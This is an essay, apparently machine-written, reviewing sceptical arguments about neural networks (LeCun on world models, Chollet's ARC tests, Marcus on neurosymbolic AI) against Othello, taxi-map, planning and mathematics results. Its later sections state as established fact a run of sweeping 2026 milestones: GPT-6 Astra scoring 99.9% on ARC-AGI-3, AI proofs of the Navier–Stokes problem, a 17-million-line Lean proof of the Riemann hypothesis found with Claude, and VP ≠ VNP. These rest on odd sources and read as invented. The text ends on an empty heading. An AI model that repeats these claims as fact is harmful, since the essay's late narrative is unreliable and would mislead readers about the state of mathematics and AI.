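LeCun defines a world model more specifically than Vitor does. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes it as a system that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the next state. A learner driver on a cliff road can predict what will happen if she turns the wheel towards the edge, so she never has to try it. A reinforcement learner without such a model might have to fall off thousands of times to learn to avoid it.

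LeCun argued that such predictions require a large amount of physical knowledge, and that no system can learn enough of it from text alone because text contains only a tiny part of it. His example on the podcast was an object on a table, which moves with the table when you push it. He believed that no text in the world explained this, so even a "GPT 5000" would never learn it.

LeCun's prediction was wrong. About a year later, ChatGPT, whose first version learned from text alone, could answer the question. A model doesn't need a sentence about that exact situation, because text contains many descriptions of trays, carts and ships carrying things along with them. The failed prediction counts against LeCun's claim about what text leaves out, though one correct answer doesn't show that a model understands physics in general.

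LeCun later quantified the argument in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. At about 20 megabytes a second, a child's optic nerve carries some 10¹⁵ bytes by the age of four. The text he used for comparison came to 2 × 10¹³ bytes, a fiftieth as much, although it would take a person 170,000 years to read. But bytes are a poor measure of useful knowledge. Most of what reaches the eye is repetitive or irrelevant. LeCun himself wants machines to discard the details they can't predict, and writers have already left most of those details out of their text.

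### Reading a board out of a network

Even if text contains enough information, a network might learn to predict it without building any model of what it describes. Experiments with the board game Othello test this. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move turns over lines of the opponent's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without being given the rules or shown a board.

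The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to work out what was on each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. It was usually right. But the probe might have been reconstructing part of the board on its own, so they also ran a stronger test. They changed the internal activity to represent a different disc on one square, and Othello-GPT's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it was using the representation to predict moves.

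*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the representation was simpler than it had seemed. The network recorded each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it was, not as black or white. Using this coding, researchers could control the network's moves by adding vectors to its internal activity or subtracting them. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. All seven learned the board layout and had very similar internal features.

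By LeCun's definition, Othello-GPT has at least part of a world model, since it tracks a state and updates it after each action. So training a network to predict sequences can produce more than a table of which moves tend to follow which. The experiments don't test his claim about how much text leaves out, because a list of Othello moves determines the board, while a newspaper article leaves out nearly everything about the scene it describes. Othello-GPT also didn't have to plan, because it learned to make legal moves rather than winning ones.

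### Good directions from a bad map

A network can also predict well with a world model that is badly wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks almost always proposed a legal next turn. The researchers also tested whether the networks tracked location. A network that does so should allow the same onward directions after any two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, and should distinguish routes that reach different intersections.

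The networks did badly on these checks. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by one network's directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some at physically impossible angles. The errors hardly mattered on ordinary trips, but when the researchers forced a network trained on shortest routes to take a detour at about 1% of turns, its success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

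Vafa's team also tested Othello networks, including one trained on random games and one trained on championship games. Both nearly always chose legal moves, but only the one trained on random games had a coherent model of the board. *Emergent World Representations* had also reported large differences between networks trained on the two kinds of game. Random play produces a wider variety of positions, which probably makes shortcuts less useful.

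In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, but when they fine-tuned it to give the forces acting on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. This result fits Pearl's complaint about curve fitting better than anything in the Othello results does. A network that predicts orbits without the law may be no help with a situation missing from its data, such as a new planet. But these were fairly small networks trained on a single kind of data, so their failures do not show that a large language model must fail in the same way.

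### Whether errors must accumulate

LeCun's other argument was about how language models write, one token at a time. PPC Land reports the version on his slides for a New York University seminar, which uses the same formula, (1 − e)ⁿ, as Dziri and colleagues' argument about long calculations. Here n is the number of tokens in an answer, and e is the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones.

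Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates how quickly the chance of an error-free answer falls as the answer gets longer. With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance halves about every 70 tokens, or roughly 50 English words. With an error rate of 0.1%, it halves about every 700 tokens. LeCun concluded that better training could lower the error rate but never remove the problem.

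As Miranda points out, this assumes that the error rate is constant and that errors are independent and permanent. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption.

The assumption that errors are permanent fails when a model can check its work. Suppose a model writes a 700-token proof with a 1% chance of error at each token. If it writes the proof straight through, the chance that the proof is correct is less than 0.1%. Suppose instead that it writes the proof in ten parts of 70 tokens, and a proof-checking program accepts or rejects each part. The model gets a part right 49% of the time, so it needs about two attempts on average. With up to ten attempts at each part, it has about a 99% chance of finishing the whole proof (0.9989¹⁰). The error rate per token is still 1%, and the model writes only about twice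 as much text.

LeCun could reply that such a system is no longer a pure language model, as he says in LeCun and Manyika about systems that generate many candidates and use a separate network to choose among them. But that wouldn't apply to models that correct themselves in their own text. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to go back over its reasoning and try another approach, while still producing one token at a time.

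Recovery is still not guaranteed. Many tasks have no program that can check each part, and a model that checks its own work may fail to notice its mistakes. Recovery also requires an accurate world model. The taxi network often got lost after a detour because its map was wrong.

### Video and LeCun's alternative

LeCun had expected networks to learn how the world works by predicting video, and he was surprised that prediction worked so well for text. He thinks language is easier because there are a limited number of possible words, so a network can give each one a probability. A video has far too many possible next frames for a network to do the same. A network that tries to predict every pixel also has to predict details that nobody could know, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

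Some evidence from video generators supports him. Kang, Yue and colleagues trained generators on videos of simulated balls that moved and collided according to simple laws (*How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, 2024). The generators were almost perfect on cases within the range of their training data but failed outside it, and making them larger didn't fix this. They seemed to copy the most similar training example instead of applying a law, and they matched examples by colour before size or speed. These networks were much smaller than commercial generators, so the result is weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. But it does show that video isn't enough by itself to give a network an accurate model of physics, even though video contains the physical information that LeCun said was missing from text.

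One of the main proposals in LeCun's 2022 paper is his own design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network called an encoder converts a video clip into a list of numbers that can leave out unpredictable details. A second network, the predictor, uses those numbers to predict the encoding of what comes next, so the system never has to generate the next frame. The main danger, which training has to prevent, is that the encoder may learn to produce the same numbers for every clip, making prediction easy but useless.

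The best-known result came in June 2025, when Meta released V-JEPA 2, a version for video. Meta's researchers trained it on over a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of robot recordings so that it could predict the effects of a robot's actions. Given a picture of the desired result, the system compared possible sequences of actions by predicting their effects, carried out the first action of the best sequence, and then planned again. Meta reported that robot arms using it in unfamiliar laboratories picked up new objects and put them in place 65% to 80% of the time. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* discusses V-JEPA 2 alongside LeCun's criticism of language models.

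V-JEPA 2 has a world model good enough for planning, which neither the Othello nor the taxi experiments showed for their networks. It has planned only short, simple tasks, and is far from being able to run a household robot. Its success supports LeCun's view that machines can learn to plan from video, but not his claim that text could never teach them enough. It is also a deep network that learned its model of cause and effect from recordings of actions, without the hand-programmed one that Pearl had expected to come first.

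In April 2026, LeCun was still calling for a new approach instead of training language models on large amounts of text, as Brown University (2026) reported. By then he had left Meta to found AMI, a company meant to build world models. It raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

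## Reasoning on unfamiliar problems

A planner needs a model of the world and must also work out steps that nobody has shown it. Many sceptics thought neural networks could not do this. They argued that a network solves a problem by matching it to similar ones in its training data, so it fails when nothing there is similar enough. In 2018 Marcus gave the example of an invented word, "schmister", defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears this definition can immediately work out whether they have one, but deep learning, he wrote, had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a definition. In a 2022 essay in Nautilus, he extended the complaint to new situations in general, where he thought such systems "frequently stumble".

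Today's language models can apply the definition of a schmister as soon as it appears in the prompt, but that is an easy case. Finding problems that are certain to be unfamiliar to a model is harder, because the models are trained on much of the web.

### Common numbers and rare ones

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues gave simple arithmetic and unit conversion problems to open models with up to 6 billion weights. The models' training text was public, so the researchers could measure how familiar a number was by counting how often it appeared there. The models did much better with numbers that appeared often. On some tasks, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the least common tenth.

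The method for multiplying by 23 is the same as for 24, so a model that had learned it should do about equally well on both. Common numbers such as 10 and 20 are also easier to calculate with, which may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The result was good evidence that these models relied heavily on remembered examples. However, the models were small and had to answer without working through the steps first.

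### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence. Developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. In simplified form, each task contributes:

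(skill × difficulty of generalizing) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Nobody can fully measure a system's prior knowledge, so Chollet designed a test that needs very little of it. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. They require basic ideas about objects, counting and geometry, but no language. Each puzzle gives about three examples of an input grid and the correct output. In one puzzle, the input contains a red shape and a blue shape, and in the output the red shape has moved until it touches the blue one. The solver must work out the rule and draw the output for a new input, with every square correct. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them.

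François Chollet wrote that ARC did not appear "approachable by any existing machine learning technique", including deep learning. He expected a successful system to search through small programs for one that turned each example input into its output. But he called his claims about what a solution would mean "highly speculative", and warned that ARC might have shortcuts he hadn't foreseen.

The scores supported him for five years. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Simple programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules had scored up to 50% years earlier.

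### Forecasts for competition mathematics

Mathematics looked almost as hard in 2021. That year Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues published *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, introducing a test of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. The best model they tested solved 6.9%, while a computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics solved about 40%. If accuracy kept rising with model size at the observed rate, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to match the student.

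Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley statistician who had helped create the test, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score in each of the next four years. They predicted 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasts were so high. He reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that Google's Minerva model had reached 50.3% in June 2022, nearly the score forecast for 2025. OpenAI's o1 reached 94.8% in 2024.

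Minerva had 540 billion weights (about 5 × 10¹¹). The estimate of 10³⁵ weights was far too high because it assumed that developers would change only the size of the model.

### What developers changed

The first change was to have models write out their reasoning. A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a model that has to give 24 × 18 immediately must do the whole multiplication within that limit. If it first writes that 24 × 10 is 240, that 24 × 8 is 192 and that the sum is 432, it can do more calculation and use the intermediate results. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a large Google model eight worked examples of this kind, and its accuracy on primary-school word problems rose from 17.9% to 56.9%.

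Minerva combined written reasoning with extra training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. It solved 33.6% of the MATH problems with one attempt at each, and 50.3% when it wrote many solutions to each problem and the most common final answer was used. This method works when wrong solutions lead to many different answers, so it can't help when a model makes the same mistake most of the time.

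Developers then added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. During this training, DeepSeek's R1-Zero began writing longer solutions without human examples to copy. Choosing the most common of its 64 answers to each problem raised its competition score by almost 16 points, to 86.7%.

Together these changes let a model improve its answer by doing more computation on a question, which the models in Razeghi's experiments could not do.

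### ARC from o3 to GPT-6 Astra

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a private set of 100 ARC puzzles, with six attempts at each puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% and wrote about 57 million tokens per puzzle. ARC Prize's revised estimates put the cost per puzzle at $26 with six attempts and $4,560 with 1,024. A person would do a puzzle for about $5.

Chollet called the result a "genuine breakthrough". He thought earlier language models had stored millions of small programs and could retrieve them but not combine them into new ones. He believed o3 combined them by searching through possible chains of reasoning. This was partly guesswork, because OpenAI had not published how o3 worked. He also noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, which may have helped with the format, although the test puzzles were different.

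He took the result as proof that "architecture is everything" and that training larger models on more data would not have been enough. The scores before o3 support his claim about scaling. His claim about architecture is less convincing, because DeepSeek got large gains in reasoning by changing how it trained an existing network, without changing the network's design.

ARC Prize has since released two harder tests. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grid format, while ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal.

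| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original ARC | GPT-3, 2020 | 0% |
| Original ARC | GPT-4o, 2024 | 5% |
| Original ARC | o3, December 2024 | 75.7% or 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Best contest entry, 2025 | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.5, 2026 | 0.43% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9% |

Chollet had expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports the 24% in the table, which comes from a contest with tight limits on computation. Without those limits, leading models had nearly saturated the test by March 2026.

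That month Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3. People could solve all of its games, but the best AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which draws on 160 recorded games, describes a common failure in which the models noticed an action's immediate effect but misunderstood how the game worked.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the games later that year. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in ARC Prize's tests the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. Many of its failures in the first setup therefore came from losing its earlier reasoning, not from being unable to work out the rules.

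The foundation had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people to learn a game, even if they eventually solved it. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median player who finished the level. That median excludes the people who did worst, since they didn't finish. ARC Prize considers this major progress but does not consider Astra artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

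### Planning with disguised words

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made familiar problems unfamiliar in a different way, by changing the words used to describe them. In Blocksworld, a standard planning exercise, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one at a time. His group also wrote a disguised version, in which "pick up" became "attack" and "stack" became "overcome". The rules were the same, so an ordinary planning program would do equally well on both.

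*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 solved about a third of ordinary block-stacking problems, but under 5% when the same kind of problem was disguised by renaming its terms. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested an early version of o1, which solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of ordinary problems that needed 20 to 40 steps. A conventional planner solved all of them in a fraction of a second.

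*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as a strong conventional planner. Disguising the words in the problems still made language models perform worse, but by less than in earlier studies, so the models had evidently learned something about planning that did not depend on the usual vocabulary.

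### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued that the new reasoning models still had a hard limit. They tested the models on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 127 for seven discs and 1,023 for ten.

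The models' accuracy fell to about zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, even though they had tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Marcus, in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* (2025), pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with a classical AI program in 1957.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with Claude and partly as a joke. He argued that writing out every move for a large tower would exceed the models' token limit, but that the models could write a short program to produce the moves. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which a small boat must carry pairs of characters across, had no solution. The Apple team had counted the models' answers to these as failures.

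Token limits explain only some of the failures. At roughly ten tokens per move, a 15-disc Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 330,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 available, but a ten-disc solution takes only about 10,000. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reran the tests and found that models still had trouble at about eight discs, but could solve river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

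Large towers, like long multiplications, mostly test accuracy over many steps, since the method is the same for ten discs as for three. A model that makes one mistake in every 200 moves would complete the ten-disc puzzle less than 1% of the time. Making such mistakes was a weakness of the 2025 models, but it's poor evidence that they could not reason about something new.

### From olympiads to open problems

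In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Each solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits, working in ordinary language. The problems are new each year, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. A sceptic could still reply that the new problems resemble earlier ones, though students train on those too.

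That reply is much weaker for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that AI first solved a somewhat famous one in May 2026, when an OpenAI model resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, and in October it released hundreds of further results.

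On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to n never differs from a simple estimate by much more than the square root of n. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after several independent checking programs had accepted it. Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the 1970s and is an algebraic relative of P versus NP (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

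Few people expected progress this fast. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved. Williams writes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus, the sceptics' best-known spokesman, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that AI could have found it alone. Alpöge had guided the work for months. Marcus also credits Lean and its library of over two million lines of existing mathematics, and he doubts that the approach will work in fields without formal proofs. He compares it to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 but had little use outside chess.

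Marcus is right about Alpöge's role, but it doesn't explain the other results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Lean can't supply good arguments, only reject bad ones. The models are also more general than the comparison with Deep Blue suggests, since the same kind of training that improved their mathematics produced models that write software and learn unfamiliar games. Marcus's doubt about fields without reliable checks is more serious, because these models learned to reason largely from answers that a computer could mark.

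Other critics object that people don't understand the proofs. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide to the argument, but it is unfinished and relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. Mathematicians have good reason to be dissatisfied, but a proof that nobody yet understands can hardly have been copied from one a person had already written.

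Combining known ideas to solve a new problem is a large part of what people mean by reasoning, and sceptics had said networks could not do it. The results count against that claim even if, as a sceptic can still say, the models only recombined known methods. Torres quotes a number theorist as saying that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

### How efficiently models learn

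The results weaken Marcus's argument more than Chollet's. By Chollet's definition, everything a system learned beforehand counts against its efficiency. Astra needed fewer actions than people within each game, but it had first trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Outsiders also don't know how many similar games it had practised. Chollet had wanted a test that systems couldn't practise for, which is hard to guarantee once the format is public.

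Cost is another measure of efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems built for these tests, found that some with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. o3 used about 170 times as much computation for its higher score as for its lower one, a gain of twelve percentage points.

A correct grid may also be weak evidence that a model has learned a reusable rule. *PotARCin* (2026) uses the original ARC puzzles to test whether models can apply an inferred rule to closely related problems. A person who understands a rule such as "the red shape moves until it touches the blue one" could also make up a new example or spot a wrong answer, but the standard ARC score measures neither ability.

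## Whether symbolic components would prove necessary

Marcus thought neural networks alone would never be as dependable as a program with explicit rules. A program that contains the rule "move the red shape until it touches the blue one" will apply it correctly to any grid, even a new one. He thought developers would have to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI, in what researchers call a neurosymbolic or hybrid system. This claim is hard to judge because people disagree about what counts as a symbolic component.

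### Variables, bindings and rules

In Nautilus, Marcus explains the idea with school algebra. A symbol is a code that stands for something, as the binary number 01000001 stands for the letter A in most computers. A variable, such as x or y, can stand for many different values, and binding assigns it one of them. Given x = y + 2 and y = 12, a program binds y to 12, adds 2 and gets x = 14. The same rule works for y = 9,000,001, even if the program has never handled that number. A network that learns from examples is not guaranteed to generalize this way, and one that Marcus trained on even binary numbers could not copy odd ones.

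He gave four reasons for building hybrids:

- Much of the world's knowledge, from recipes to technology, exists mainly in symbolic form, and relearning it all from scratch would be wasteful.
- Deep learning still struggled with arithmetic.
- Symbolic programs were better at calculation, complicated reasoning and searching databases, and engineers could more easily prove that they worked.
- Networks are black boxes, so nobody knows exactly why they make a decision or how to correct a wrong one.

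The first reason was weak even in 2022, because written language is symbolic and GPT-3 had learned from a lot of it. The others described real weaknesses, but a weakness in current networks doesn't show that symbols are the only way to fix it.

Marcus had set out a fuller programme in 2020, with hybrid design as the first of four steps. The second was a large store of abstract knowledge, much of it about causes, such as the fact that a broken bottle of any size usually leaks some of its liquid. The third was reasoning with that knowledge. The fourth was what he called cognitive models, which track the people and objects in a situation, much as a video game tracks a character's location, health and possessions. Without something like this, he wrote, AI systems would "forever resemble GPT-2".

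Marcus conceded that an earlier attempt at the second step, Cyc, had not produced compelling results despite thousands of person-years of work. The computer scientist Doug Lenat began the project in 1984 to write down common sense in precise logical form.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thought projects like Cyc repeated an old mistake. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods which exploit more computation eventually beat methods based on human knowledge. Building in what researchers know helps at first, but progress then levels off while computers keep getting cheaper. The chess computer Deep Blue relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program in an understanding of chess. Statistical methods also won in speech recognition, and in computer vision neural networks replaced hand-designed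 ways of finding edges and shapes.

In *A Better Lesson*, Brooks replied within a week that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People design each network and its training, and label its data. They also built convolutional networks to recognize an object anywhere in a picture. Brooks thought vision networks needed more of this built-in help. One had mistaken a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, which no person would do, because people know that stop signs are red. He also objected to how much power the computing took, since a driverless car's computers used about 2,500 watts and a human brain uses 20.

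Brooks was right that every network starts with some built-in structure. But his best example, convolution, is a way of sharing weights and involves no rules about symbols, so it supports built-in structure in general rather than Marcus's programme in particular. Marcus answered Sutton differently, arguing that games and speech recognition are closed-ended while common sense is open-ended. Language models have since made their greatest advances on open-ended tasks, with very little hand-written knowledge, which favours Sutton's view.

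### Three versions of the claim

Definitions of a neurosymbolic system vary widely. In 2020, the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted such systems into six types. The broadest includes ordinary language models, since their inputs and outputs are words, and the most ambitious has a symbolic reasoning engine inside a neural network. Mättas, Järv and Tammet use a stricter definition in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, counting a system only if symbolic structures with well-defined meanings take a direct part in its learning or inference.

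Arguments about necessity run together at least three claims, which different evidence would refute:

- The architecture claim is that developers must build symbolic machinery into a system's design. A general-purpose network without such machinery would refute it by doing the tasks that supposedly required it.
- The tool claim is that networks must work with outside tools, such as search procedures, programming languages or proof checkers. A network that did the same tasks equally well without them would refute it.
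- The implementation claim is that any successful network must somehow carry out symbolic operations, even if nobody designed it to. To refute it, researchers would have to look inside a successful network and find nothing that works like variables and bindings.

The architecture claim is the strongest and the implementation claim the weakest. In his 2020 paper, Marcus argues for hybrids, but his "strong bet" is only that any robust system will have some mechanism for binding variables and operating on them. He accepts that a successful network without such a mechanism would be a defeat for symbol-manipulation. If the mechanism were found inside a network, he would count that as a victory for both sides.

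### Go and proteins

Marcus's favourite examples of successful hybrids come from DeepMind. AlphaGo combines neural networks with tree search, which works through possible sequences of moves. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, far too many to search, so one network picks out promising moves and another estimates who is winning. Marcus points out that the networks play worse without the search.

AlphaGo therefore supports the tool claim, at least for Go. But it is also consistent with Sutton's view, because he names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. He considers search general-purpose, though Marcus calls it symbolic. They disagree more about how much human knowledge a system needs, and there AlphaGo Zero supports Sutton's view, since it learned without any human games.

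AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is a better example of built-in knowledge. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) describe it as a differentiable system (one that gradient descent can train) whose design includes many constraints from geometry and biology. They say only that this is in the spirit of neurosymbolic AI. Like convolution, AlphaFold 2 shows that human knowledge can make a network much better at a particular job, but it is a poor test of whether a general system needs explicit rules.

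### NetHack

The result that most encouraged Marcus in 2022 came from a 2021 contest in NetHack, a 1987 game. Its dungeon is different every time, so memorising a map is useless. The best symbolic program beat the best neural entry by almost 3 to 1 in median score. *Dungeons and Data* (2022) puts the ratio of their mean scores at nearly 5 to 1.

The winner, AutoAscend, had no neural network. It read the screen, tracked the state of the game and switched between hand-written strategies. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) lists routines for fighting monsters, choosing safe food and exploring. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the overall plan was to stay on the first level until the character had enough experience, then descend quickly. One routine dipped a long sword into a fountain to obtain Excalibur.

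Marcus suspected that AutoAscend won because the game requires reasoning about objects and their abstract relationships. The Excalibur routine suggests a simpler explanation. AutoAscend's programmers could write in what players already knew, while a reinforcement learning agent had to find such tricks by trial and error. A beginner couldn't work out the fountain trick by abstract reasoning. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) suggests that future contests encourage teams to use the NetHack wiki and recordings of human games. The contest was good evidence that prior knowledge helps, but it didn't show that the knowledge had to be written by hand as rules.

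AutoAscend was also far from winning the game. Its median score put it in the top 7% of human players, most of whom die early, but the best programs' median was several orders of magnitude below the score of a typical human win. Many teams had pursued points instead of trying to go deeper into the dungeon.

A year and a half later, *LuckyMera* (2023) still described AutoAscend as the best open-source NetHack program. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that networks can cope with unfamiliar games, but those games are much smaller than NetHack, so the result doesn't show whether a network can now beat AutoAscend.

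### Olympiad problems with and without a formal language

Mathematics provides a fairer comparison, because hybrids and language models have attempted the same kind of problem. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a symbolic deduction engine, which applies rules of geometry to derive whatever it can from the given facts. If this doesn't prove the theorem, the language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine runs again. DeepMind trained the language model on artificial problems generated by a symbolic program, as Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* explains.

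AlphaProof, from the same company, writes its proofs in Lean. A language model proposes steps, a search procedure explores them, and Lean checks each one. In 2024 AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The ordinary-language models that reached the gold-medal standard a year later wrote their solutions without a geometry engine or a proof checker. This is strong evidence against both the architecture claim and the tool claim, at least for problems of olympiad length. Some entrants still used Lean in 2025, and Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that the start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs for five problems. The ordinary-language models had solved the same number, so Lean was also a good way to reach this level.

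Defenders of hybrids can reply that symbolic programs may have helped to train these models. DeepSeek, for instance, used a simple program to check answers when it trained R1-Zero. But this is different from claiming that a model needs symbolic components when it runs, since a network can learn from a checker and then reason without one.

Specialised hybrids also faced competition from general models that could use the same tools. Numina-Lean-Agent, described in the newsletter Import AI, lets a general coding agent use Lean. It solved every problem in the 2025 Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, matching systems with many more parts designed for mathematics. This result is evidence that tools are useful, but it counts against building mathematical machinery into the system itself.

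### Chatbots that run code

In 2023, OpenAI added a tool called Code Interpreter to ChatGPT. The model writes a short Python program, a conventional interpreter runs it, and the model reads the output before it answers. The model therefore doesn't have to work through every step itself, such as each move in a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, cites a reply to Apple's puzzle study in which models did much better once they could run code. He also cites a launch chart showing that xAI's Grok 4 scored far higher with tools than without on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test.

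Two smaller experiments measured more clearly what a symbolic part can add. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a Tufts University study of robots solving the Tower of Hanoi with blocks. The researchers compared a hybrid that used a symbolic planner with networks that turn images and instructions directly into movements. Scientific American describes the other experiment, in which Jiayuan Mao of MIT used a network to recognise objects in a picture and a symbolic program to answer questions such as whether one was behind another.

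| Task | Network alone | With a symbolic part |
|---|---|---|
| Three-block Tower of Hanoi | 34% success | 95% success |
| Four-block version, absent from training | Failed | 78% success |
| Questions about objects in pictures | 99% accuracy from 700,000 examples | 99% from 70,000 examples, or 92% from 7,000 |

The hybrid in the Tufts study also used almost a hundred times less energy. These are large advantages, but people already knew the rules of both tasks and could write them down. A planner is almost ideally suited to the Tower of Hanoi, and Marcus himself notes that the Tufts system was purpose-built.

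A tool is also useless if the model can't describe the problem to it correctly. In 2023, Marcus and Lenat asked GPT-3 to translate a question into Cyc's logical language. The question was about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The translation looked right at first, but it implied that the date was touching the object. Tools became more valuable as models got better at such translation, so it makes little sense to credit the gains to either alone.

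### Proofs too long for anyone to read

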